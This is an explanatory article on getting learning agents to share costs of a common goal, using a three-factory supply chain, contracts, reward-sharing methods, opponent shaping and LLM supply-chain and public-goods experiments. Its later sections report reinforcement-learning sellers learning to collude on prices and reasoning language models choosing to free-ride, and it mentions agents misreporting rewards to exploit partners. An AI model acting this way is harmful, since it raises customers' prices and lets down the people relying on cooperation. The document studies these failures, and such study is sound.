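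Fixed rules are harder to manipulate than a manager that learns. A factory can teach a learning manager to pay more by refusing to cooperate, but its refusal can't change a charge or permit limit that the manager has set in advance. However, fixed rules don't adapt when prices or capacities change. A reasonable compromise would be to revise them rarely, using demand and supplier data, which a single factory finds harder to influence than its own record of accepting offers.

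All these schemes need someone who can enforce them. Ng and colleagues accept that nobody can impose VCG payments on agents outside a platform built for the purpose. In a supply chain, the cheap supplier could enforce permits by refusing orders without them, but this would lose it sales. If it would rather sell 300 parts late than 160 with fewer delays, the manager has to compensate it as well.

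## Can the agents solve it among themselves?

Agents in small games can often solve the problem among themselves, and a binding contract would solve it for the three factories. Without a contract, agents can pay one another, punish defection or influence what the others learn. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from games with two players and a few actions. Agents that are willing to cooperate may still fail because each expects a different division of the cost, and agents that do cooperate may do so at their customers' expense.

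### A contract for the expensive supplier

In the simplified week with one day of cheap production, 140 parts must move to the expensive supplier. Each costs 3 extra, so the bill is 420, or 140 per factory. The factories don't have to buy equal numbers of fast parts, because they can settle up afterwards:

| Factory | Parts moved | Extra cost | Settlement | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 240 | receives 100 | 140 |
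| B | 50 | 150 | receives 10 | 140 |
| C | 10 | 30 | pays 110 | 140 |

Each factory's reward rises from 0.67 to 0.93. The contract could enforce the agreement by fining a factory slightly more than 3 for every promised part it fails to move, and by requiring the settlement payments in any case. Keeping the promise would then be cheaper than breaking it, whatever the other two factories do. The expensive supplier's invoices would show who had complied, so the factories would not have to reveal their stocks or profits.

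Fligler calls this kind of agreement a *losing contract*. A player who defects gives up some of its own reward, and nobody else receives it. In his example, two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing therefore saves a suspect one year if the other is silent and five years if the other confesses. If both agree in advance that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years, each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so neither serves the extra years. In general, the penalty must exceed the most a player could gain by defecting.

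Fligler also recommends that the contract take effect only if everyone signs, so that nobody risks being the only one bound by it. He proves that signing is then each player's best choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

The factories' threshold complicates this, because B and C can profitably meet the target without A. If A expects them to, it will refuse to sign and earn 1.17 instead of 0.93. The clause works only if B and C can convince A that they would rather forgo the bonus than meet the target without A.

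Demand also varies, so a contract for 140 parts would fall short in busy weeks. The factories could instead agree that each will move a third of $0.8D - 100$ parts, where $D$ is total demand. Even in the busiest week, with 450 orders, each would pay 260 for a bonus worth 300.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell brought formal contracts into multi-agent reinforcement learning by letting agents agree in advance to binding transfers of reward. Such contracts still need an enforcer, but the agents choose the terms and supply the transferred reward themselves.

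### Paying one another during play

Agents can reward each other as they act, even without a contract. In *gifting*, each agent has an additional action that gives reward to another agent. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (LIO), a method from 2020, replaces this single action with a learned function that sets the rewards according to what the other agents do.

Paying for cooperation can be a social dilemma too. Under the reward that rises steadily with punctuality, factory B loses about 0.0029 on each part it moves, while A and C each gain 0.0021. Neither A nor C would gain if it covered B's loss alone. Both could gain by sharing the payment, but each would prefer the other to pay.

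The size of the payment also matters. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, analyse an earlier method, MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value $x$. In a prisoner's dilemma, these tokens make cooperation the better choice only if

$$x \ge \max\left\{P - S,\ \frac{T - R}{3}\right\},$$

where $R$, $P$, $T$ and $S$ are the four payoffs defined earlier. With payoffs of −1, −2, 0 and −3, a token of 1 is just enough. If all rewards become ten times larger, the dilemma is the same but the token would have to be worth 10.

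DRIVE, the method that Altmann and colleagues propose, avoids fixed amounts. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own recent average and sends back the difference. If the difference is negative, the first agent's reward falls by that amount and the neighbour's rises by it. When one agent repeatedly exploits another, the two therefore swap rewards. With the factories' idealised figures, treated as a two-player game, the result is:

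| Own choice / other's choice | Original reward | Reward with DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0.42 | 1.17 |
| Defect / cooperate | 1.17 | 0.42 |
| Defect / defect | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Cooperation now pays better whatever the other factory does, and this would still be true if all four rewards doubled.

Altmann and colleagues tested this by changing the scale of the rewards over 4,000 rounds of training, with 20 runs per method. In one test the rewards grew to five times their original size, in another they shrank to about 2 per cent of it, and in a third they started at ten times the original and rose in steps. Agents using DRIVE cooperated about as much as before in all three. In a fourth test, where rewards periodically came close to zero, their cooperation dipped briefly and recovered. Agents using MATE, with the token fixed at 1, kept cooperating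 only in a harvesting game with 12 agents and steadily growing rewards. Those using LIO kept cooperating in a four-player coin-collecting game but cooperated much less in the other games. When rewards did not change, MATE did about as well as DRIVE, so DRIVE's main advantage is that it does not need retuning.

These tests changed every agent's rewards in the same way. If only the price of fast parts rose, the factories would be playing a different game, and cooperation might no longer be worthwhile.

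DRIVE also depends on honest reports, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Suppose two cooperating factories both earn 0.92, but one reports an average of 0.42. The method's formula then lowers the honest factory's reward to 0.42 and raises the liar's to 1.42. The agents in the experiments could not lie, because they followed the protocol automatically.

With more than two agents, the payments may not balance either. If a free-rider earns 1.17 while two others earn 0.92 each, and only the free-rider sends out its reward, it loses 0.25 but each of the others gains 0.25. The imbalance is harmless in a training signal, but independent firms would have to cover the missing 0.25.

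### Tit-for-tat without a single cooperative move

Agents that can't pay one another can still reciprocate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a *tit-for-tat* player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In a Markov game, however, there may be no single move to copy.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a solution by Lerer and Peysakhovich. Their agent learns a cooperative policy, which maximises the players' total reward, and a punishment policy. It follows the cooperative policy until it detects that the other player has departed from that policy, then switches to punishment.

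Training the cooperative policy normally requires knowing the other player's reward. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, remove this requirement by having the agent imagine itself in the other's place. Let $Q(s, x, y)$ be the long-run reward the agent expects in state $s$ if it does $x$ and the other player does $y$. The cooperative policy maximises

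$$Q^C(s, a_i, a_j) = Q(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q(s, \hat a_j, a_i),$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the agent's prediction of how the other player will respond to $a_i$. The last term swaps the two roles, and $\alpha$ determines how much weight it gets.

In the prisoner's dilemma they use, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. With $\alpha$ set to 1 and only immediate payoffs counted, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate values cooperating at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4. If it expects defection, the values are 0 + 4 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. It cooperates in both cases, so a selfish partner can exploit it.

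The agent therefore also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the last term instead of adding it. While cooperating, it keeps a running total of how much worse off the other player's actions have left it than it would expect with a cooperator. When the total passes a limit, the agent follows the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation.

Morri and colleagues paired this agent with an ordinary PPO learner in three repeated games. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2.

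| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO learners | Always-cooperative agent / PPO learner | Total with switching agent and PPO learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 0.7 / 3.7 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 2.9 / 3.8 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 4.9 / 8.5 | 16.8 |

Both agents in the last column were learning at the same time. In the first two games, a single reciprocating agent was enough to make a selfish learner cooperate almost all the time.

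Punishment was less useful in a small version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. Two PPO learners earned a total of 14 points. The total was 18 when a PPO learner played with an always-cooperative agent and 16 when it played with the switching agent, which tried to knock its partner out of the game far more often. Results varied by up to 5 points between runs, so these differences could be due to chance.

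The method is limited to two players, partly because a player with only one opponent knows who defected and can punish that opponent alone. But when the supply chain misses its target, a factory can't see who ordered too few fast parts. If it retaliates by going back to cheap parts, it also harms any factory that cooperated.

### Shaping what the others learn

Reciprocating agents influence learners by responding to their actions. In *opponent shaping*, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the others learn. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), some methods build the opponent's learning step into the agent's own learning rule, while others learn from experience with many opponents how to influence them.

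The best-known learning rule of this kind is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two players' policies and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their long-run rewards, player 1 changes its policy by

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta\, \bigl(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\bigr)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2 .$$

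The first term is ordinary learning, which moves player 1's policy in the direction that improves its own reward. In the second term, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how player 1's policy affects what player 2 will learn next, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much that learning benefits player 1. Player 1's step size is $\delta$ and player 2's is $\eta$.

A simplified case with two factories shows what the second term does. Moving a part costs a factory 3 and benefits each of them by 2. Factory 2 moves $x$ parts, and a week later factory 1 moves $\rho$ parts for each of these. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards are

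$$V_1 = 2x - 0.9\rho x, \qquad V_2 = -x + 1.8\rho x .$$

Factory 2 gains by moving parts once $\rho$ exceeds 0.56. An ordinary learner in factory 1's position never reaches that value, because for any fixed $x$ it earns more by lowering $\rho$. LOLA adds $1.8\,\eta\,(2 - 0.9\rho)$ to the slope of factory 1's profit with respect to $\rho$, to account for factory 2 learning to move more parts when $\rho$ is higher. If $\eta$ is 10, LOLA raises $\rho$ from zero as long as factory 2 moves fewer than 40 parts.

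This limit falls to about 30 when $\rho$ reaches 0.56. Above the limit, the immediate loss from reciprocating outweighs the gain from factory 2's next learning step, and LOLA does not account for later steps. If the factories' orders did not depend on earlier weeks, the second term would be zero under the steadily rising reward, because one factory's orders would not change what another gains by moving a part.

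LOLA also has to know the other player's policy parameters, rewards and learning rule. Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, needs only estimates of how good each action is for each agent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula as

$$A^{*,i}_t = A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \ne i}\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Bigr)A^j_t .$$

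The *advantage* $A^i_t$ is how much better an action turned out for agent $i$ than the agent expected. The inner sum is positive if things have recently gone well for agent $i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The result is a form of reciprocity. Suppose an action costs agent $i$ 1 and benefits another agent by 2, and let $\beta\gamma = 1$. If the inner sum is 1, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so agent $i$ learns to repeat the action. If the inner sum is −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, so it learns to avoid the action.

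A newer method does not need to be told anything about the opponent after training. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to act as the learning rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own record of play to update its policy. In tournaments across four two-action games and the Coin Game, this rule had the best average score. It also ranked first when each method played against a copy of itself. This second result is less surprising because the rule had a direct incentive in training to cooperate with itself: 40 per cent of the weight was on matches between copies, in which each received credit for the average of both players' rewards.

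Most demonstrations of opponent shaping use problems far smaller than the factories'. A policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can consist of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LOLA only in that game and a two-player coin game, using published results, because LOLA takes so much computation with large neural networks. A factory observes about 175 numbers and chooses among 10,000 combinations of orders. Advantage Alignment is the most promising candidate for a problem of that size. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies* describes it as working with more than two agents, continuous actions and incomplete information.

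Even if shaping succeeded, the result might still be unfair. Lee and colleagues note that an agent can also use shaping to exploit others. In the two-day version of the factories' game, a factory skilled at shaping could teach another to pay for all the fast parts every week.

### Agreeing to cooperate, but on different terms

When a game has several cooperative equilibria, agents have to agree on one. Stastny and colleagues argue that most experiments hide this difficulty, because they use games with one obvious form of cooperation and test agents only with the partners they trained with.

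They used a repeated version of *Bach or Stravinsky*, in which two players want to attend the same concert but disagree about which. If both choose Bach, one receives 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each receives 2, which is a lower total but an equal split. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

The tit-for-tat agents in the experiment aimed to maximise either total reward or total reward minus a penalty for inequality. The table shows average rewards from 40 training runs per method.

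| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both seek the highest total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, both penalise inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one with each goal | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every pair could have cooperated, but the last pair earned nothing because each agent treated the other's way of cooperating as a defection and punished it.

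The factories could have the same problem if their costs differed. Suppose fast parts cost factory A an extra 5 each, while B and C still pay 3. There are at least three reasonable ways to divide the 140 parts:

| Rule | A moves | B and C each move | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 0 | 70 | 420 |
| Equal numbers of parts | 47 | 47 | 513 |
| Equal costs | 32 | 54 | 485 |

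If A's developers trained their agent to expect the split with the lowest total cost, while B's and C's trained theirs to expect an equal split, A would move no parts and B and C would move 47 each. The chain would miss its target by 46 parts, and B and C would each have spent 141 for nothing.

A contract with payments can reduce this conflict. B and C move 70 parts each, and A pays each of them 70, so every factory bears a cost of 140. That is less than any of them would bear under the equal-cost rule. The factories can then keep the total cost low and still share it fairly, though they have to agree on the payments.

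Stastny and colleagues also consider a scheme in which two agents announce which outcomes they would accept, and one is chosen at random from those acceptable to both. Agents that accept several outcomes are less likely to end up in conflict, but they are easy to exploit, because a partner can choose to announce only its favourite.

### Carriers that learn to bargain

Learning agents can agree on how to divide the savings from cooperation if they have a way to bargain. *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) simulates three delivery companies, each with one depot and three customers. The companies can shorten their routes by serving one another's customers, but they have to decide who takes part and how to divide the savings.

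In each round, a randomly chosen company proposes a group of partners and a division. If every member accepts, the agreement is final. Otherwise another round begins, up to ten in total.

Companies can sometimes save more by leaving others out of an agreement. In one example, three companies together save 0.88, or 0.29 each if they share the saving equally. Companies 1 and 2 save less in total without the third, 0.76, but they get 0.38 each, so they do better to leave it out.

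At the start of training, proposers claimed up to 90 per cent of the savings. The other agents then learned to reject such offers, and proposers learned to make more equal ones. By the end, the agents divided the savings almost equally and needed an average of 1.03 rounds to agree. They proposed the group that was best for themselves 77 per cent of the time, and on average the groups they proposed saved 3.9 per cent less than the best ones. For a simple program that always proposed an equal division among all three, the corresponding figures were 62 per cent and 8 per cent.

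This partly answers Stastny and colleagues. The carriers reached agreement despite having different goals, but they learned to bargain together and so could develop a common expectation of what was fair. Stastny and colleagues found that cooperation broke down between agents from separate training runs. Mak and colleagues tested the carriers on new delivery problems but did not try such pairings. The carriers also had equally spaced depots, shared all their delivery data and could rely on the agreed payments.

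When bargaining, factories have less leverage over a reluctant partner than carriers do. A carrier outside the agreement gets none of the savings, so it has good reason to make an acceptable offer, but a factory that refuses to contribute still receives the punctuality bonus if the other two meet the target.

### Cooperation against the customers

Agents that learn to cooperate with one another may also learn to keep prices high. Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, trained two competing sellers with DDPG, the factories' algorithm. In their market, the competitive price is 0.473, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is 0.925. Their *collusion index* measures how far the average price $\bar p$ has moved from one to the other:

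$$\Delta = \frac{\bar p - 0.473}{0.925 - 0.473} .$$

| When the sellers change prices | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment | 0.785 | 0.69 |
| At independent random times | 0.635 | 0.36 |
| The same, seeing the rival's price after a delay of 1 | 0.599 | 0.28 |
| The same, with a delay of 2 | 0.609 | 0.30 |

The unit of delay is the average time between one seller's price changes. Murthy and Pandey suggest that when both sellers move together, each can respond to the other straight away, but when their timing is random, they often react to outdated information.

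The simultaneous sellers also changed prices twice as often, so they had more experience to learn from. This doesn't seem to explain the difference, because sellers that changed prices just as often but at random times had an index of at most 0.40. But a high index doesn't prove collusion. When sellers changed prices even more often, the index rose above 1.9 in two of five runs because the learning algorithm had broken down. The main comparison also used only two sellers and five runs per condition.

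Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, tested more directly for collusion by checking whether sellers had learned to punish price cuts. After training, they cut one seller's price and compared the rival's reaction with that of an untrained algorithm. Their sellers used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of how good each price is in each situation. Changing prices at different times again reduced collusion, but much less when each seller could see the other's current price. When sellers saw only an average of the rival's recent prices, they colluded only if their price changes usually coincided.

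Evidence on other algorithms and markets is mixed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that neural-network algorithms learned to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs. Conjeaud and colleagues, however, cite work in which more advanced algorithms outperformed Q-learning without colluding. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) found that learning agents can also collude when they sell a fixed supply by a deadline, as airlines and hotels do.

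Cooperation on delivery helps customers, whereas sellers in a cartel profit by charging them more for the same product. Factories that split the cost of fast parts give their retailers better service, and in Akatsuka and colleagues' simulation they can't charge more for it because every item's price is fixed at 10.

Real factories that set their own prices could use an agreement both to fund punctuality and to increase their profits. The contract for fast parts costs each factory 140 a week, or 1.40 per item. If all three raised their price by 1.40, the retailers would be paying for punctuality. If they raised it by 4 instead, most of the increase would be extra profit. Factories that compete for customers could also agree to deliver late, because none would then have to pay for fast parts to keep up with the others.

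Measures against price collusion may also hinder useful cooperation. The factories all place their orders on the same day, and they could reciprocate more easily if they saw one another's orders. But the pricing algorithms colluded most when moves were simultaneous and behaviour was visible. A safer design would let the factories share and enforce commitments about fast parts, keep prices out of their communication, and let the retailers see the terms.

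## Do agents built on language models under-supply shared goals too?

Agents built on language models often under-supply shared goals too, but not always for the same reasons as the three factories. In supply-chain simulations, they lose money mainly because they plan badly. In public-goods games, models that reason at length before acting often decide to keep their points because that earns them more. None of these experiments includes a shared bonus for on-time delivery, so they provide only indirect evidence about a supply chain like the factories'.

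### A goal in a prompt

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. Developers turn it into an agent by describing a situation and a goal in a written prompt and treating the model's reply as its action. In most of the experiments below, the model doesn't change during the game, so unlike the trained factories, it doesn't adjust its policy to collect more reward. It can still react to earlier rounds that appear in its prompt.

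A failure can therefore have at least three causes. A factory agent whose prompt asks for maximum profit may buy only cheap parts because it is following its instructions. A model may also have habits from its earlier training, such as sharing equally or treating every game as a contest. Finally, an agent may try to deliver on time but order the wrong quantity.

Experimenters can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the agents deliver on time once the prompt asks them to serve the whole chain, the original instruction was the problem. If they still fail, poor planning is more likely, just as a planner's failure when it is given the total reward suggests poor learning. If different models respond differently to the same prompt, the difference reflects their habits.

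### Beer and delayed deliveries

The usual test of supply-chain agents is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and each decides every week how much beer to order from the next stage up. Storing beer costs money, unfilled orders cost more, and deliveries take weeks. Human players typically produce the bullwhip effect, in which orders fluctuate more the further a stage is from the customer.

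Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, replaced the players with language models. They used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 as the less sophisticated reasoners, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 as the more sophisticated ones. Each agent had to minimise its own storage and backlog costs over 20 periods while customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8. The team ran each set-up 32 times. When all four stages used the same model, the variance of orders rose along the chain by 74 to 82 per cent.

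The variance fell when the agents could also see the other stages' stocks and backlogs:

| Model at all four stages | Median order variance, own data only | Median order variance, shared data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |

Average variances fell further, from 31 to 14 in the case of GPT-5, because sharing data prevented some of the most extreme swings.

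Jiang and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to short-sighted and self-interested ordering. Short-sightedness probably explains more of the swings, because the agents that reasoned better had the same selfish goal but lower costs and order variance. The team also tested a simple rule that ties each stage's stock target to recent demand, and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect under that rule. If agents can avoid the swings by following a better rule, they don't need to make sacrifices for one another.

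An agent that forgets what it has already ordered can harm both itself and its supplier. Suppose a retailer sells 8 cases a week and is 4 cases short of its target stock. It orders 12 cases, which take three weeks to arrive. If it forgets that 4 extra cases are on the way, it orders 12 again in each of the next two weeks. It ends up with 8 cases too many, and the wholesaler sees a jump in orders even though customer demand hasn't changed. The retailer gains nothing from over-ordering, so this isn't free-riding.

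### Training the Beer Game agents

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a 25-week Beer Game 30 times with identical customer demand to see how much the same agents' results vary between runs. With GPT-5 mini at every stage, the average cost was 3,927, but the worst run cost 8,644. A small model, Qwen-3 4B, did better, averaging 1,585 with a worst run of 2,847.

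Even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, Qwen's orders differed between runs, and the differences grew over time and towards the factory end of the chain. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*. They sampled 10 or 100 answers for each decision and used the most common one, but the variation remained. Picking the most common answer should remove occasional random slips, so this suggests that the model lacks a sound ordering rule. They also report that untrained models overreact to backlogs and neglect deliveries already on the way.

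They then trained Qwen with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model plays several games and training reinforces the decisions that led to lower costs than in the other games. They also tried skipping this training and instead capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand.

| Version of Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Worst of 30 runs |
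|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| One model trained for all four stages | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Long and colleagues attribute the improvement from training to system-wide feedback. They also trained a separate model for each of the four stages on that stage's own costs, and these models did worse than the untrained model. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence for a team reward.

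However, the successful training rewarded agents for keeping their own costs low, not the team's. Of the several reward designs tested, including one based on the chain's total cost, the best judged each order by the later costs of the agent that placed it. This design produced the 952 in the table. The unsuccessful training also rewarded agents for keeping their own costs low. The main difference was that the successful version trained a single model on all four positions, while the unsuccessful version trained a separate model for each.

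A shared model learns from four times as many decisions per game. Once it learns to order steadily, it does so at every stage, which makes each agent's customers and suppliers more predictable. These advantages could explain the result even if incentives had not changed. The experiment supports pooling experience across the chain, but a fair test of team rewards would compare agents rewarded for lowering their own costs with agents rewarded for lowering total costs, while keeping the number of models the same.

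The spending cap also suggests planning errors, because it only prevents very large orders and doesn't change the agents' goals. Choosing the right cap requires some idea of future demand, which the experimenters had but companies in a real supply chain might not have.

### Small changes to the prompt

The prompt told each agent to "minimize your total supply chain costs". This could mean the agent's own costs or those of the whole chain, although the prompt went on to list the costs the agent itself faced. Long and colleagues also tested a more specific instruction, to minimise a weighted average of backlog and storage costs, in a 20-week game:

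| Model | Average cost, general goal | Average cost, specific goal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 3,956 | −44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7,093 | 4,734 | −33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,758 | −15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 2,620 | +22% |
| Qwen | 728 | 1,236 | +70% |

These figures suggest that the effect on more advanced models is not negligible, although the team describes it that way. Some of the difference for GPT-5 mini could be chance, since its results vary so much between runs, but chance is a less likely explanation for the increase for Qwen. The table may contain errors, because two models have exactly the same cost in the first column, and the row for Qwen names an older version than the text does. Still, a single sentence in the prompt seems able to change costs by as much as many of the interventions under study.

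More information did not always help either. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but more advanced models did better with current demand alone. Data on stocks and deliveries in progress helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, which conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' results. The two teams used different models, prompts and demand patterns, so designers would have to test which data help their own agents.

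GPT-5 mini's average cost in the 20-week game was 2,142, a third lower than the student teams' average of 3,207. But a few very bad results raised the students' average. The median team's cost was 1,735, below GPT-5 mini's average, and the best team's was 696, slightly below Qwen's average. The models' clearest advantage was in avoiding very high costs, but the comparison rests on only 11 student results, after the researchers excluded one extreme case.

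### When collaborators hoard

Agents can also fail when their designers want them to collaborate. *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) simulates a supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer for 150 days, with average customer demand of 10 items a day. The simplest version uses fixed stock targets and no AI. A "selfish" version lets an AI agent at the manufacturer place large emergency orders after a shortage. In the collaborative version, AI sets the stock targets and the manufacturer manages ordering for the chain.

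Dhar reports that an early collaborative design served customers even worse than the fixed targets did. The agents built up stock upstream, and too little of it reached the retailer. The final design solved this by having the manufacturer send stock before the retailer ran out.

This is a failure of procedure, because agents with a shared aim won't move goods unless one of them has that job. It is weaker evidence about how language models behave, because in Dhar's main test of strategies an ordinary program replaced the model's plan-generating step and fixed rules stood in for expert judges. The hoarding may therefore reflect the rules Dhar wrote more than any tendency of the AI.

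### Agents that run whole firms

Some newer benchmarks give agents wider control of a business. *CoffeeBench*, from 2026, simulates two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers that negotiate and trade for 90 days, each aiming to maximise its own net income. The model under test runs one roaster, and fixed reference agents run the other firms. The score is that roaster's income, which could rise because the roaster creates more value for the chain or because it takes more from its trading partners. To measure the effect on the shared result, the benchmark would also need to report the six firms' combined income and how often customers received coffee on time.

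*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues) comes closer to the factories' capacity problem. Its language-model retailers have limited budgets and bid against one another for limited stock, so one retailer's purchase leaves less for the others. They then set prices and advertise to customers. But unlike the factories' cheap supplier, the auction makes retailers pay more when stock is scarce.

An agent may struggle even without rivals. In 48 runs of *MerchantBench*, eight language models ran an online shop for a simulated year. The best set-up finished with 27.3 per cent of the human participants' average net assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting, and others failed to respond to delayed feedback such as refunds and bad reviews. An agent with these weaknesses could miss a delivery target under any incentive scheme, because it might not notice in time that its orders were late.

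### Why reasoning models contribute less

Public-goods games are a better test of incentives, because they require hardly any planning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) placed models in groups of four and gave each player 100 points. A player could keep its points or put them all into a pool, which the game doubled and divided equally among the four. Each contribution of 100 returned 50 to every player, including the contributor. In the earlier notation, $c = 100$, $b = 50$ and $n = 4$, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone contributes, each player gets 200 points, but a player who keeps its points while the other three contribute gets 250.

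Li and Shirado tested five pairs of models. In each pair, one version reasons at length before answering and the other does not. They ran every version 100 times.

| Version without / with extended reasoning | Contributions without reasoning | Contributions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off / on | 99 | 93 |
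| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off / on | 64 | 0 |

The reasoning version contributed less in every pair, but the size of the gap varied widely. In the first three pairs, the two versions are separate models that may differ in other ways. The last two pairs are cleaner comparisons because each uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Their results also differed the most. With reasoning on, Qwen stopped contributing altogether, while Claude barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without extended reasoning, so a model's earlier training matters too.

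A further test with GPT-4o supports the view that reasoning itself reduces contributions. The model contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when the prompt required 15 reasoning steps. In one five-step example, it compared the outcomes and then chose to maximise its own interest. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also made it contribute less.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Llama-3.3-70B, a model without extended reasoning, contributed about 90 per cent, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series averaged about 40 per cent. In their written thoughts, the reasoning models sometimes identified free-riding as the best strategy for personal gain.

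Unlike the retailer that forgets its deliveries, these models interpret the game correctly. Keeping its points is the best choice for an agent whose goal is to maximise them in a single round. A developer who wants a different result has to change the goal or the payoffs.

Repeating the game changes this calculation. Li and Shirado also had groups play ten rounds in which everyone saw the others' past choices. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained an average of 3,932 points out of a possible 4,000, while groups of four o1 agents gained 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents tended to earn more than their GPT-4o partners, whose contributions fell over time. In groups with two of each, fewer than half of the agents were contributing by the end.

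The incentives did not force the o1 groups into such a poor result. The earlier condition for grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects, gives

$$\gamma \ge \frac{c-b}{(n-1)\,b} = \frac{100-50}{3 \times 50} = \frac{1}{3} .$$

The prompts left open whether more rounds would follow, so agents that cared only about their own points could have sustained full cooperation if they had thought the chance of another round was at least one in three. The o1 agents reasoned well enough to see the gain from defecting, but did not find or agree on a strategy that would have made all of them better off. They therefore had a coordination problem in the repeated game as well as an incentive to free-ride.

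A hundred trials of one prompt give a precise estimate of how a model answers it, but they are weak evidence of how the model would answer a differently worded one. The models in these experiments also date from 2024 and 2025, which makes them several generations old by late 2026. Current models might be better at free-riding or better at finding cooperative strategies, and we can't tell which from the older results.

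### Watching the others free-ride

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) finds that showing agents what the others do can make coordination worse. The experimenters had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, play 20 rounds of six games. Every agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result, but could not send messages. The experimenters then added as many as 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. With all 90, every agent could see the past actions of all the others.

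In three of the games, what suited an agent also suited the group, and more links tended to raise total rewards or leave them unchanged. More links tended to lower total rewards in the other three: a public-goods game, a threshold public-goods game, and a game in which agents crowd into the same venue. In the ordinary public-goods game, groups did best with no links.

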